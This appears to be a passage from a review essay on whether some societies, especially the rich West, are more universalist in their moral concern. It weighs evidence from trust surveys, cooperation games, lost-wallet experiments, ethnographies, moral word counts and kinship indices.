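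Cappelen and colleagues compared this gap with their composite universalism score in the 47 countries that had both. The raw correlation is −0.41, so countries that divide money more evenly also tend to have smaller trust gaps. When the researchers held national income constant, the correlation strengthened to −0.64. Controlling for a third variable usually weakens a correlation, and it strengthens this one because income pulls the two measures apart. Write T for the trust gap, U for universalism and Y for income. The partial correlation is then

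(r_TU − r_TY × r_UY) / √((1 − r_TY²)(1 − r_UY²)).

The raw correlation between the trust gap and universalism, r_TU, is −0.41, and the correlation between universalism and income, r_UY, is −0.24. For the partial correlation controlling for income to equal −0.64, the correlation between the trust gap and income has to be about −0.5. This is only approximate, because the −0.24 comes from all 60 countries. Richer countries therefore tend to be slightly less universalist with money but have clearly smaller trust gaps. The two measures agree fairly well among countries of similar income, but they give opposite answers about whether richer countries are more universalist.

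This agreement calls for some caution because Cappelen and colleagues did not plan the analysis before they had the data, and trust figures were missing for India, Israel, Algeria and Uganda, four of the five least universalist countries. A wish to look good could also produce the correlation, though they argue that this is unlikely. If people in some countries feel more pressure to sound fair-minded, that pressure would lead them both to split money evenly and to claim that they trust foreigners.

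The larger limitation is that trust is partly a belief about how other people behave. A woman may care as much about strangers as about her brother and still refuse to lend them money because she believes, rightly or wrongly, that strangers in her city often cheat.

### Cooperation with compatriots and foreigners

In economic games, people choose whether to share money they could keep. Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, ran the same online experiment with 18,411 people in 42 countries. Each participant had 10 units, each worth two and a half minutes of the average local wage, and chose how many to give to a partner, who faced the same choice. The researchers doubled every unit given. Each partner ended with 10 units if both kept everything and 20 if both gave everything. If one gave everything and the other kept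 everything, the giver ended with nothing and the other with 30. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person earns more by keeping, but both earn more if both give than if both keep.

Every participant made 12 such choices, each with a different partner and without learning what the partner did. Four partners were compatriots, four came from other named countries, and four had no stated nationality. For half of the choices, the researchers promised to publish the decision under the participant's chosen nickname.

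Participants gave away about 41% of their units on average, and they gave more to compatriots than to other recipients. The gap was small, at 0.22 of a standard deviation, but it was in the same direction in all 42 countries and statistically significant in 39. Publishing the decisions made people more generous to everyone but did not make them favour compatriots more, which suggests that they did not favour compatriots mainly to earn a good reputation at home.

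Romano and colleagues conclude that countries hardly differ in how much they favour their own. Their figures run from 0.05 in Peru and 0.06 in Nigeria to 0.40 in Canada and 0.44 in Venezuela, which looks like a lot of variation, although with about 400 people per country some of it is noise. Rule of law, effective government, tight kinship, historical exposure to the Western Church, religiosity and past disease did not explain which countries favoured their own more. Australia, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and New Zealand were all above the average, so rich Western countries do not stand out as impartial.

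The game matches the money splits only loosely. For the 33 countries in both studies, the rank correlation between composite universalism and favouritism in the game is about −0.25. The negative sign is expected, because universalist countries should favour compatriots less, but with so few countries chance would produce a correlation this large roughly one time in seven. China, lowest in the survey, is among the highest for favouritism in the game (0.38), and Nigeria and Peru are relatively universalist on both measures. Canada and Venezuela, in the middle of the survey, are at the bottom in the game. The comparison is rough because half of the composite score concerns strangers at home.

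Countries did differ in how much people gave to partners of any nationality. Romano and colleagues found that people gave more in countries with individualistic and egalitarian values, long exposure to the Western Church and little history of infectious disease, and where it is easy to form new relationships. Americans gave 48% and New Zealanders 47%, compared with 34% in Japan and 35% in Indonesia, though Bolivians gave the most, 49%. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance and tested many explanatory variables, so some of these links may not replicate.

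Participants also expected compatriots to give more than foreigners, and those expectations were correlated with favouring compatriots. Someone who gives more to a compatriot may simply be responding to what she expects to get back. The experiment left out family, friends and neighbours, to whom people are most partial, and it reached only people who had joined online survey panels. In Pakistan, 24% of participants were women.

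### Lost wallets

In all of these measures, people know they are being studied. Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues avoided this in *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019) by handing in 17,303 "lost" wallets in 355 cities in 40 countries. A research assistant gave each wallet to an employee at the counter of a bank, theatre, post office, hotel or police station, said he had found it in the street and was in a hurry, and left. The wallets were transparent card cases containing a grocery list, a key and three copies of a business card with a man's name and email address, and some also held the local equivalent of $13.45. The researchers waited up to 100 days to see which employees would write to the owner.

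People reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. The researchers think people see keeping the cash as theft and care more about avoiding that than about the gain. Concern for the owner also played a part, because in three countries people reported wallets with a key, which is useful only to the owner, 9.2 percentage points more often than wallets without one.

The share of lost wallets that people reported ranged from 14% to 76% across countries. Switzerland and Norway had the highest rates, China and Morocco had the lowest, and the United States was in the middle, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website on ethics. Cohn and colleagues found higher rates in countries whose moral norms extend beyond the in-group, and Discover magazine reports that people in countries with stronger family ties returned fewer wallets. These results match the common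 view of the West as impartial. The wallet ranking agrees with the money splits in the universalism survey for China, but not for Morocco, which ranks sixth in that survey, or for Switzerland, which ranks slightly below the middle.

The Chinese result depended heavily on using emails as the measure. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in China and also counted how many wallets they could recover. The email response was similar to the original, but they recovered far more wallets than it suggested. Many employees were evidently keeping the wallet safe until someone came for it. Because Cohn and colleagues counted only emails, nobody knows how many wallets the staff kept safe in the other 39 countries.

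Yang and colleagues also argued that this was a cultural difference, with people in more collectivist Chinese provinces more likely to keep a wallet safe, but their regression cannot support this claim. It included a separate baseline for each city as well as a measure of how collectivist each province was. The city baselines already absorb every difference between cities, including differences in provincial collectivism, so the regression could not estimate the effect of collectivism separately. Statistical software typically deals with this by dropping some of the baselines, and the estimate then depends on which ones it drops.

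Tannenbaum, Maréchal and Cohn reanalysed the data in several ways and never found a statistically significant effect of collectivism. Yang's team replied that the problem did not arise because a province is a larger unit than a city. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *A bizarre failure in the review process at PNAS* (2024), explained that they were wrong, because a provincial figure is still constant within each city. He added that a small study whose results are not statistically significant cannot reveal anything about culture. This dispute does not affect the finding that staff kept many wallets safe without writing to the owners.

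Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized studies in China*, replaced the email address with a code for WeChat, the messaging app that most Chinese people use every day. They handed in 660 wallets without money in Beijing and Shanghai, and people reported 59.3% of them. The original figure was 7%. They warn against comparing the two figures directly, because they also changed the cities, the institutions and the messages on some of the wallets. Even so, a large part of China's place at the bottom of the ranking probably reflects how people there contact each other. The same may be true of other countries where few people use email for such things.

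Even a perfect wallet experiment would measure only how people treat strangers, while universalism depends on whether they would do more for someone close to them, such as a cousin. A society in which everyone returns strangers' wallets but gives their savings to their brothers would rank first on wallet returns and near the bottom on money splits.

### Groups that are neither close nor distant

The money splits, the trust index and the game all sort people into an in-group and an out-group. Real acquaintances, such as a colleague in another department, are often in between. In *Going Beyond the In-/Out-Group Dichotomy*, Houf and Schwieren (2026) used real money to test how 376 people from two German universities treat such in-between groups. They defined groups by four things members could share: a preference for paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, a university, an online session, and a short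 task that three people did together.

Participants rolled a die 60 times in private and were supposed to follow a rule for allocating tokens between groups after each roll. Nobody could check the rolls, so participants could break the rule to help their own group. Over many rolls, an honest person's allocations come close to the split expected by chance, so favouritism shows in the totals even though no single lie can be proved.

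Participants consistently favoured their own group at the expense of the out-group. They treated a group that shared only one feature with them like the out-group, whichever feature it was. Only a group that shared two features, including the university, received about what the die would have given it. Participants made this distinction only in the second half, after they had read the instructions and the description of the groups again.

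If people generally sort others this way, their concern falls in steps as social distance grows, and having things in common makes no difference until there are enough of them. The global survey found a more gradual decline, from family to friends and neighbours to people of the same religion or ethnicity. But these are averages over thousands of people, and an average can look gradual even if each person draws one sharp line, because they draw it in different places. The distinctions also took time to appear, which matters because a telephone respondent hears each question only once.

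However, the groups in this experiment were based on whether people preferred Klee's paintings, which matters less to most people than religion does, and the participants were mostly students. Houf and Schwieren cite an earlier experiment in which a shared religion alone raised trust and cooperation between people of different ethnic groups.

### What people think they owe

People can also judge others' choices instead of making their own. In *What We Owe to Family*, McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020) gave short stories to Americans recruited online. In one story, John helps a woman who is moving in down the hall carry her furniture. In one version she is a stranger, and in another she is a cousin he hasn't spoken to in years. In further versions, both are moving in and John helps only one of them.

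When only one person needed help, the 209 participants in the first study rated John slightly better for helping the stranger (6.27 on a seven-point scale) than for helping his cousin (6.07). When both needed help, they rated him worse for choosing the stranger (4.91) than for choosing the cousin (5.35). The researchers attribute this reversal to obligation. John owes the stranger nothing, so helping her is generous, while helping his cousin is partly his duty. If he helps the stranger instead of his cousin, he neglects that duty.

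The same pattern appeared in a second study with 193 people. In a third, with 304, the extra credit for helping a stranger disappeared but the penalty for passing over a relative remained, so the penalty is the more secure finding. Participants also thought it was worse to play video games instead of helping a cousin than instead of helping a stranger. But they judged John more favorably if he helped the stranger instead of his cousin than if he helped nobody. In a fourth study, the researchers asked whether John had fulfilled or violated an obligation, and the answers accounted for all of these patterns.

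The preference reversed in the last study, where the stories gave people roles that call for impartiality, such as a professor helping new students. Participants then thought better of those who helped a stranger instead of a relative. An American who expects professors to ignore family ties and cousins to honour them is applying different principles to different situations. The interviewers in the global survey asked people to imagine giving away money they had earned, which suggests a private role. If they had asked how a mayor should divide public money, universalism scores would probably have been higher, and countries might have ranked differently.

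McManus and colleagues studied only Americans, but a 1990 study by the psychologists Joan Miller, David Bersoff and Robin Harwood compared how Indians and Americans judged someone who refused to help a child, a friend or a stranger. Indians tended to see refusing as a moral failing in every case, even when a stranger had a small need. Americans tended to see it that way when a life was at stake or when a parent ignored a child's fairly serious need, and otherwise often treated helping as a personal choice.

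This result is compatible with India's place near the bottom of the universalism ranking because the two studies measured different things. A man who believes that he must help a stranger in need, and that he owes his brother even more, will give his brother most of the $1,000. He will still feel more strongly obliged to strangers than an American who splits the money evenly but thinks nobody has to help anyone. What Indians said about hypothetical refusals in 1990 may also differ from what they do.

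Julia Marshall and colleagues later asked children aged about five to ten and adults in the United States, Germany, Japan, India and Uganda about obligations to help. The youngest children generally said that everyone has to help someone in need, including strangers. Older children and adults tended to say that parents are most obliged, then friends, then strangers, though this pattern was stronger in some countries than in others. Children therefore seem to learn partial duties as they grow up, at least in their explicit judgments, which fits poorly with Mencius's view that concern begins in the family and extends outward.

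### Caring more for strangers without caring less for family

The principle of impartial beneficence holds that people should promote everyone's well-being as much as they can, regardless of relationship. Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2025), in *Impartial Beneficence Predicts Greater and More Uniform Concern for Others Across Social Relationships*, ran three preregistered studies with 1,716 Americans to see whether people who endorse this principle spread their concern more evenly. They asked participants about one relationship at a time: how much people in it should care for each other, how much blame they deserve if they don't, and how guilty the participants would feel if they didn't.

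People who endorsed impartial beneficence had more even concern for others because they cared much more than average about distant people, without caring less about those close to them. The universalism score can't distinguish caring more about strangers from caring less about relatives. If a woman gives her sister a weight of 0.9 and a stranger 0.3, her universalism score under the logarithmic formula is 0.3 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 25%. If she comes to care twice as much about the stranger, her score rises to 0.6 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 40%. If she instead comes to care half as much about her sister, it rises to 0.3 / (0.45 + 0.3), which is also 40%.

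The method of Earp and colleagues has the opposite weakness, because respondents can say that everyone deserves a great deal of care without having to choose whom to help. People who tend to choose the top of any scale would also produce this pattern. The researchers did find that impartial beneficence was unrelated to a wish to be generally admired, which makes simple showing off less likely. A sensible reading is that people can extend their ideals to more people without caring less about anyone, but they have limited time and money to divide. Money splits remain the better measure of how people weigh communal and universal concern when the two conflict.

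### Moral questionnaires across countries

A more basic difficulty with questionnaires about moral values is that the same answer may mean different things in different countries. Atari and colleagues review problems with the original moral foundations questionnaire. In an early comparison, people in Asia cared more than Westerners about loyalty and purity, and very slightly more about care, fairness and authority. But everyone had answered in English on an American academic website, so they were hardly typical of their countries.

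A later test in 27 countries found that the short version of the questionnaire did not measure the foundations in the same way everywhere. For example, if a loyalty item carried more weight in Persian than in English, Iranians could score higher than Americans even if both valued loyalty equally. In most countries far from the Western model, the answers to the care and fairness items were not consistent enough to make a reliable scale. Enke treats these two foundations as universalist, so the universalist half of the comparison is weakest there, where researchers most need it.

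Atari and colleagues wrote new items, tested them on 3,360 people in five populations, and gave the resulting questionnaire to 3,902 people in 19 populations, in the participants' own languages. In a final study of 1,410 people in three populations, they compared its scores with other measures. They used a statistical method that lines up answers from different populations while allowing some items to function differently between them, and found that the questionnaire worked reasonably well across cultures.

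The revised questionnaire also makes comparisons of impartiality more complicated. The old fairness scale mixed equality with proportionality, and a person can want both, such as a decent income for everyone and higher earnings for people who work harder. The foundations most closely tied to the rest also varied between populations. Researchers can now compare with more confidence how much people in different countries value equality or loyalty, but respondents still do not have to choose between a relative and a stranger. Someone can score high on both care and loyalty, and those scores would be little help in predicting how they would divide $1,000.

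### Are people in the rich West more universalist?

The measures disagree about rich Western countries, and they do so in a fairly regular way.

| Measure | What it records | Do rich Western countries stand out? |
|---|---|---|
| "Most people can be trusted" | how much people trust others in general | yes, above all the Nordic countries |
| Trust index | trust in in-groups minus trust in out-groups | yes, as part of a wider pattern in rich countries |
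| Lost wallets | how often people contact a stranger who lost something | mostly, but email habits distort the ranking |
| Games, total giving | how much people give to any partner | partly, since giving rises with individualism |
| Games, favouring compatriots | giving to compatriots minus giving to others | no |
| Money splits | share given to the more distant person | no |

Three of the four measures on which the West does well record how people treat or regard others in general, with no comparison to their own group. The two measures that compare what people give to insiders and to outsiders do not single out the West. Romano and colleagues measured both general giving and favouritism in the same people. The amount people gave to partners of any nationality varied with culture, but their favouritism toward compatriots did not vary with any of the same cultural factors. Much of the disagreement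 between measures therefore seems to come from two separate traits, treating strangers well and treating them the same as one's own group.

The trust index does not fit this explanation, because it also compares insiders with outsiders, yet the gap is smaller in rich countries. The difference between belief and preference probably matters most here. Courts that enforce contracts and police who answer calls make it safer to deal with strangers, so people can trust strangers more without caring about them more. These institutions have much less effect on people's trust in their mothers, which rarely depended on them, so the gap shrinks. This fits the finding that the trust index and the money splits agree better once income is held constant, and that general trust is higher in well-governed countries. But this account is inferred from correlations between countries, and income is also correlated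 with education, city life and much else.

The remaining explanations, including hypothetical stakes, are weaker. When Romano and colleagues randomly gave some participants in Brazil, India and Poland real money, those participants favoured their compatriots about as much as the others did (p = 0.74). This agrees with the 2014 meta-analysis by Balliet, Wu and De Dreu. None of these tests involved relatives, though, so real stakes might still change how people divide money between a brother and a stranger, and the effect might differ by country.

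Unrepresentative samples are a problem for Romano's online panels and for the small studies on which cultural psychologists first based their picture of the West. But they cannot explain why the results on trust conflict with those on money splits, because both the World Values Survey and the Gallup survey set out to interview nationally representative samples.

The evidence still supports a narrower claim about the West, that people in many rich Western countries trust strangers more, and may well treat them better in everyday dealings, than people in most other places do. There is little evidence that they care about strangers more *relative to* their own families and compatriots, and the best direct measure suggests they care slightly less. Henrich and other cultural psychologists would have to argue either that the money question misses what matters about impartiality or that the West's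 distinctive trait is a readiness to deal with strangers. The second argument seems easier to defend. Testing it properly would require asking the same people, in many countries, how they would divide money, whom they trust, and how they expect strangers to behave.

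## What folklore, ethnographies and word counts show

Surveys and games reach only living people who agree to take part. To study anyone else, researchers rely on what those people said or wrote, or on what a visiting anthropologist wrote about them. Some read these texts passage by passage and judge what each implies, while others count words. Both methods are fairly good at showing which duties people recognise, but much worse at showing how people choose between a cousin and a stranger.

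### Ethnographies of 60 societies

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting property. They used the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of ethnographies (anthropologists' descriptions of how a people lives), and took its standard sample of 60 societies from around the world, including the Akan, the Maasai, the Hopi and the Highland Scots.

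They collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms and decided whether each one showed people treating any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. Curry and Mullins read all of them, and a third reader who did not know the hypothesis checked the 1,426 that seemed relevant. The readers found 962 moral judgments, 961 of them favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where stealing openly could earn admiration because it showed the thief feared nobody. Seven other paragraphs about Chuuk supported respect for property.

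The readers found no society that condemned any of the seven behaviours, but they didn't find every behaviour in every society. Helping kin appeared in 47 of the 60, helping one's group in 44, and fair division in only nine. Many of the gaps probably reflect thin records, since the readers found more of the behaviours in societies with more paragraphs in the archive (a correlation of 0.43).

The near-perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the readers counted any mention of "family loyalty" as approval. An ethnographer's choice of a warm English phrase could therefore decide a society's score. But the readers were also looking for condemnation, and they would probably have noticed a society that despised helping relatives. In a comment published with the article, the psychologist Paul Bloom mentioned utilitarian friends who deny that kinship has any special moral weight. Curry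 and colleagues replied that they had searched for such views and found none, so they regard Bloom's friends as outliers. Mozi, who founded a school of thought, was also an outlier in this sense.

The seven behaviours do not include helping a stranger, which limits what the study can show about universalism. The instructions for coding respect for property covered not stealing "from your group at least". The readers often had to leave out praise for sharing and generosity because they could not tell whether the ethnographer meant sharing with kin, with friends or with people in general. That was sensible in a study of cooperation, but it means that the record often does not show exactly whom people included.

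So people in all these societies may recognise the same duties and still rank them differently or apply them to different people. Curry and colleagues could record whether a duty was present but not how strongly people held it. Their impression was that family came before the wider group in some societies and after it in others. Rankings can differ even within a tradition. In another comment, the philosopher David Wong recalled that Confucius thought a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi thought a son should follow what is right rather than his father when the two conflict. Someone coding these texts could mark both men as approving of duty to parents.

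Societies also differ in whom a rule covers. *Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024), which extended the work to 256 societies, includes an account of Bedouin who regarded stealing an enemy's cattle as a feat to be proud of. On Wogeo, an island off New Guinea, people thought it a good joke when their boys raided another village's gardens. According to one ethnographer, Navajo people who were not close relatives expected payment for helping each other. Alfano and colleagues call their results evidence for "moral universalism", by which they mean that the same values turn up everywhere. A society can share all seven values and still apply most of them only to its own members.

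Curry and colleagues conjecture that fairness was so rare in the records because people in these societies may have dealt far less often with mobile strangers of equal status than with relatives, neighbours and chiefs, and so had less need of rules about such strangers. Their strict definition of fairness also lowered the count.

### Folktales

Folktales are closer to a people's own words than an anthropologist's summary is. In *Folklore* (2021), the economists Stelios Michalopoulos and Melanie Meng Xue used the anthropologist Yuri Berezkin's catalogue of motifs (recurring images and episodes) from the oral traditions of about 1,000 societies. They checked that a group's motifs reflected known facts about its geography and social life. They found that people today are more trusting in communities whose tales more often show tricksters being punished.

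Of these results, this one bears most directly on strangers, but the connection is loose. A tale in which a cheat comes to a bad end may teach that cheating anybody is wrong, or only that cheating one's neighbours is. The people of Wogeo could have told such a tale and still laughed about the raided gardens. Also, the outcome measured is general trust, which is weak evidence of whether people favour their relatives when they have to choose.

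### Scoring a sentence by hand

Reading thousands of paragraphs is slow, so many researchers count words instead. The usual tool is the Moral Foundations Dictionary, which Jesse Graham and Jonathan Haidt created for a word-counting program (see *Other Materials* on the theory's website). It lists words for each moral foundation and separates virtue words, such as "loyal", from vice words, such as "betray". Many entries are stems, so "loyal" also matches "loyalty". The program calculates what percentage of a text's words appear on each list.

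Take two invented sentences of 12 words each:

- "Brave sons stay loyal to the clan, and cowards betray their family."
- "Fair judges grant equal rights to distant strangers and to their neighbours."

The first sentence scores 3 / 12, or 25%, for loyalty because "loyal", "betray" and "family" are on the loyalty list. The second scores 25% for fairness because "fair", "equal" and "rights" are on the fairness list. The program sorts both sentences correctly, but without using "clan" and "strangers", the two words that show whom the speaker has in mind, because neither is in the dictionary. If the judges granted equal rights only "to loyal members of their family", the fairness words would count the same.

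The program also ignores negation. "No son need stay loyal to his family" counts as loyalty talk, though the speaker rejects the duty.

Alfano and colleagues provide an unusually good test of the method because they could compare word counts with human judgments of the same paragraphs. They built a new dictionary for the seven cooperative behaviours and applied it to 9,653 paragraphs about ethics. For 2,436 of these, Curry's team had already recorded which behaviours people approved of. The word counts matched those judgments about 80% of the time, but they greatly overcounted approval of helping kin. Human readers had found it in 138 paragraphs, while the word-count model flagged 579, of which only 110 were correct. A model that never flagged helping kin would have been right 94% of the time.

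Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa between word counts and human judgments was 0.25 for helping kin and 0.10 for helping one's group. Between the first judgments of two sets of human readers, it was 0.52 and 0.47. Alfano and colleagues argue that the errors are about equally common in the old and new societies, so the seven values are probably about as widespread in the 196 new societies as in the old ones. Their argument is reasonable for a rough tally, but word counts produce too many false alarms to be a good guide to any one society.

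### An index of universalist language

To place speakers on a scale from communal to universalist, Enke combined the counts for four foundations in his study of American politics. The lists differ in length, and a speaker may prefer to praise virtue or to condemn vice, so he averages within each list first. For each foundation, the score is

f = ½ × (virtue words used / virtue words on the list + vice words used / vice words on the list),

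and the index is

(care + fairness − loyalty − authority) / number of words in the text, leaving out common words such as "the" and "to".

Suppose every foundation had 20 virtue words and 10 vice words. The clan sentence uses two loyalty virtues and one vice, so its loyalty score is ½ × (2/20 + 1/10) = 0.1. Eight of its words count towards its length, so its index is −0.1 / 8 = −0.0125. The sentence about judges uses three fairness virtues and no vices, so its fairness score is ½ × (3/20) = 0.075 and its index is about +0.009. The clan sentence is further from zero because its vice word comes from a list half as long and so counts double. The absolute numbers mean little, so Enke converts them into standard deviations.

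He applied the index to speeches in the US Congress from 1945 to 2016. From the mid-1960s to 2000, the language of Congress became more universalist by about 40% of a standard deviation, mainly because members used more universalist words. The change was larger among Democrats, and the parties moved apart. Since the early 2000s both have moved back towards communal language.

The starting date fits the civil rights era, and the trend may well reflect a real change. But some words in the dictionary fit their categories poorly. "Secure", "war" and "fight" are on the care list, so a promise to fight a war and secure the border scores three points for universalism. "Foreign" and "immigrant" are among the loyalty vices, so a plea to welcome foreign students and immigrants scores two points for communal morality. The loyalty list also includes "communism", so speeches denouncing communism in 1955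 made Congress look more communal. A decline in such speeches could explain part of the later shift, though not the growth in universalist words.

Candidates are at least consistent in how they speak. When Enke split campaign documents in half, the scores of the two halves correlated at 0.52. Among candidates with enough documents, a candidate's average score in one campaign year correlated at 0.88 with the score in the next.

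Sze-Yuh Nina Wang and Yoel Inbar reached a different conclusion about the parties. They analysed 2.6 million congressional speeches from 1981 to 2017 and about 687,000 Twitter messages, and found that the differences between the parties did not fit moral foundations theory, according to PsyPost's *Members of Congress with less political power make greater use of moral language*. The speeches they analysed overlap heavily with Enke's, so the answer seems to depend on how researchers combine the counts. The trend has more support. *The Moral Values of Congress* (Burnett and Atari, 2026) scored 17 million utterances from congressional hearings since 1873, along with historical newspapers, and found that the language of care rose over time in both.

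### A century of books

Books include more authors than text from Congress does. Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam (2019), in *Twentieth century morality*, tracked 304 moral words and stems in the English-language part of Google Books from 1900 to 2007. They expressed each word's yearly frequency as a percentage of its peak, then averaged the words in each moral foundation. This keeps common words like "family" from outweighing rare ones like "comrade".

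Loyalty words rose almost in a straight line through the twentieth century, so the counts do not show a steady retreat from group loyalty. Harm words, which belong to the care foundation, declined gently until about 1960, apart from rises around the two world wars, and climbed steeply from about 1980. The wartime rises are hardly evidence of compassion, because the list of harm words includes "war".

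The steady rise in loyalty words combines two different trends. Words about one's own group, such as "family", "group" and "nation", rose steeply until about 1970 and then declined somewhat. Words about outsiders, such as "enemy", "foreign" and "terrorist", were flat or slowly falling until the mid-1960s and then rose steeply. Neither trend shows how writers thought people should treat outsiders.

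Wheeler and colleagues also wanted to know whether concern for individuals had replaced concern for groups. They dropped the question because their fairness words followed no common trend, so they could not build an index like Enke's. When they split the words at random into two halves, the halves moved in opposite directions over the century (a correlation of −0.82).

The researchers acknowledge that Google Books may contain a growing share of scientific literature, but they think this makes any rise in moral language more meaningful, because scientific prose is relatively neutral. That argument is weak for loyalty, since "group" and "family" are everyday technical terms in medicine, chemistry and biology. It is also uncertain how to read the curves. In the journal article, the researchers were surprised that loyalty words had not risen around the world wars. *Changing morals*, a popular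 account of the study in The Conversation, describes "discernible bumps" in the loyalty curve around both wars.

### Translation, changing meanings and unrepresentative authors

Nearly all of this work uses English words, and translating a dictionary is difficult. Chinese has a single word, *xiao*, for the duty to love, support and obey one's parents. The Moral Foundations Dictionary puts "family" under loyalty and "obedience" under authority, so a translator must put *xiao* in one list, the other or both, and each choice gives Chinese texts different scores. English stems don't carry over either, because Chinese words do not change their endings. A difference between the scores of English and Chinese texts may therefore come from the translator's choices.

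Words also change meaning over time. Calling someone "discriminating" was once mostly a compliment, and a fixed word list can't reflect the change. Ramezani et al. (2026) have built an open tool that automatically reconstructs how a concept's moral associations developed over time. *Lexical ambiguity in political rhetoric* argues that dictionary methods miss the context of moral arguments, and proposes comparing whole sentences using embeddings, which are lists of numbers assigned so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. This should help with cases like "fight a war", but it can't supply information that an author left out, such as who was sharing with whom.

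Even if texts were read perfectly, they would be evidence about their writers, who are seldom typical of their society. Politicians also adapt their language to their audience. Enke found that Donald Trump's language became much more universalist around the time his last rival left the 2016 Republican primaries, while Hillary Clinton's became more communal when she won the Democratic nomination. Their values are unlikely to have changed that suddenly, but they had begun to address a different set of voters.

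Ethnographers do not even belong to the societies they describe. Alfano and colleagues note that the archive is mostly in English and consists of descriptions of other people's morals. It also treats each society as a unit, so it cannot show whether young and old or rich and poor disagreed. Ethnographers of the same people can also disagree. One wrote that the Navajo believed every debt must be repaid. Another wrote that they saw no moral obligation to return a favour, and quoted a man who had thanked him by telling him he could do it again some day.

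### Do texts and surveys agree?

Enke reports that about 280,000 Americans filled in the moral foundations questionnaire on a public website between 2008 and 2018, and that their answers became considerably less universalist over that period, in line with the recent trend in Congress. The respondents chose to take part, and more than nine in ten had been to college. Some of the dictionary's words also come from the questionnaire, so the two measures are not fully independent.

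Enke's comparison of candidates is a stricter test of the word counts. If the counts capture something voters care about, candidates who use universalist language should do better in counties where people give universalist answers. He found that this held reasonably well in the presidential contests from 2008 to 2016, but not always. In 2008 Barack Obama's language was more communal than Clinton's, yet he did better in the more universalist counties.

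The ethnographies can be roughly compared with the 60-country survey by region. Alfano and colleagues found the highest share of family words in paragraphs about Asia (1.13%) and the lowest in those about South America (0.67%). This matches the survey, in which people in East and South Asia strongly favoured those close to them and Latin Americans did so less. But Africa came second for family words (1.04%), while sub-Saharan Africans were among the most even-handed people in the survey. The regional differences in word use are also small compared with the variation within regions.

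People can talk a great deal about family and still divide money evenly. The ethnographers' interests may matter too, since many anthropologists who worked in Africa in the mid-twentieth century mainly studied clans and lineages. Their records of who lived with whom and whom people could marry, the kind of fact economists use to measure kinship tightness, are more reliable because they depend much less on the observer's choice of moral words.

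## Kinship and the medieval Church as explanations

The best-known explanation of why some societies are more universalist than others holds that people learn to care most about those they depend on for their living. In this account, children learn that kin come first where an extended family farms together, feeds its members in bad years and defends its land, while they learn rules that hold for everyone where people have to deal with non-relatives. The explanation draws on ethnographers' notes about who lived with whom and whom people could marry. A more specific version adds that the medieval Western Church, which became the Roman Catholic Church, made Europeans more impartial by forbidding cousins to marry and so breaking up their clans.

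### How family structure could shape morality

A farmer's cousins may help him bring in the harvest, feed his children when the crop fails, and defend his fields against another village. Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues (2019), in *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation*, argue that close-knit kin groups became more valuable once people began to produce food, because they could defend land and organise work. Mobile hunter-gatherers had more use for ties spread over a wide area, which they could call on when disaster struck locally. Marriage customs often fit these needs, since marriage between cousins strengthens an existing tie between families, while marriage between strangers creates a new one.

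Such a group survives only if its members don't cheat each other, and some simple game theory shows why honesty is easier among relatives. Suppose that cheating a partner brings a single gain *g* and ends the partnership, that the partnership is worth *b* in every later season, and that it has a probability *p* of continuing from one season to the next. Honesty then pays if

g < b × p / (1 − p).

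Suppose cheating gains a farmer 100 and the partnership is worth 20 a season. He and a cousin who will farm next to him for life might have a *p* of 0.95, which makes the future worth 380, so neither cheats. With a passing trader, *p* might be 0.5 and the future worth only 20. He will stay honest with the trader only if some other penalty for cheating adds at least 80.

Guilt could sustain cooperation among strangers, because it hurts even if nobody finds out. So could belief in a god who sees everything, a court, or a bystander who accepts a personal loss to punish cheats. In *Kinship Systems, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Culture*, Enke (2018) contrasts these methods with those that suit a group of relatives. Shame works among people who will keep seeing each other, and revenge is practical for a victim who knows where the offender lives. Accepting a loss to punish someone who cheated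 a stranger makes sense only to people who care about strangers, so it should be rarer where kinship is tight.

Moral values fit the same pattern. A rule like "stand by your family" sustains cooperation inside the group, while "treat everyone fairly" sustains it among people who may never meet again. Neither arrangement is better overall. Jonathan Beauchamp, who wrote the Church study with Schulz, stresses the trade-offs in the Harvard release *Mapping the end of incest and dawn of individualism* (2019), since tight families also provide a financial safety net.

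### An index of kinship tightness

Enke (2019), in *Kinship, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Moral Systems*, combined a stylised model of these ideas with tests on many kinds of data. He describes his measure of kinship in the working paper of the same title (Enke, 2017). It comes from the Ethnographic Atlas, in which the anthropologist George Murdock coded the customs of 1,265 peoples as they were before industrialisation. The average entry dates from 1898. Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn later added 46 peoples, mainly to improve the coverage of Europe. The index combines six customs:

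| Custom | What counts as tight kinship | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Household | extended families rather than independent couples with their children | 0.35 |
| Home after marriage | the couple joins the husband's or the wife's family | 0.42 |
| Cousin marriage | first cousins may marry (half a point if only second cousins may) | 0.19 |
| Polygamy | present | 0.34 |
| Descent | people trace it mainly through one parent's line | 0.54 |
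| Clans | members of a clan live together in their own quarter | 0.50 |

Enke derived the weights using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of several variables that captures as much as possible of the differences between cases. He then rescaled the sum so that the loosest kinship system scores 0 and the tightest 1. A people with single-line descent, clan quarters and couples who join the husband's family, but none of the other customs, would score roughly (0.54 + 0.50 + 0.42) / 2.34, or 0.62. The exact figure also depends on how common each custom is in the Atlas. The index captures only about 35% of the variation in the six customs, so the customs go together rather loosely. Cousin marriage has the smallest weight, and the main results hold without it.

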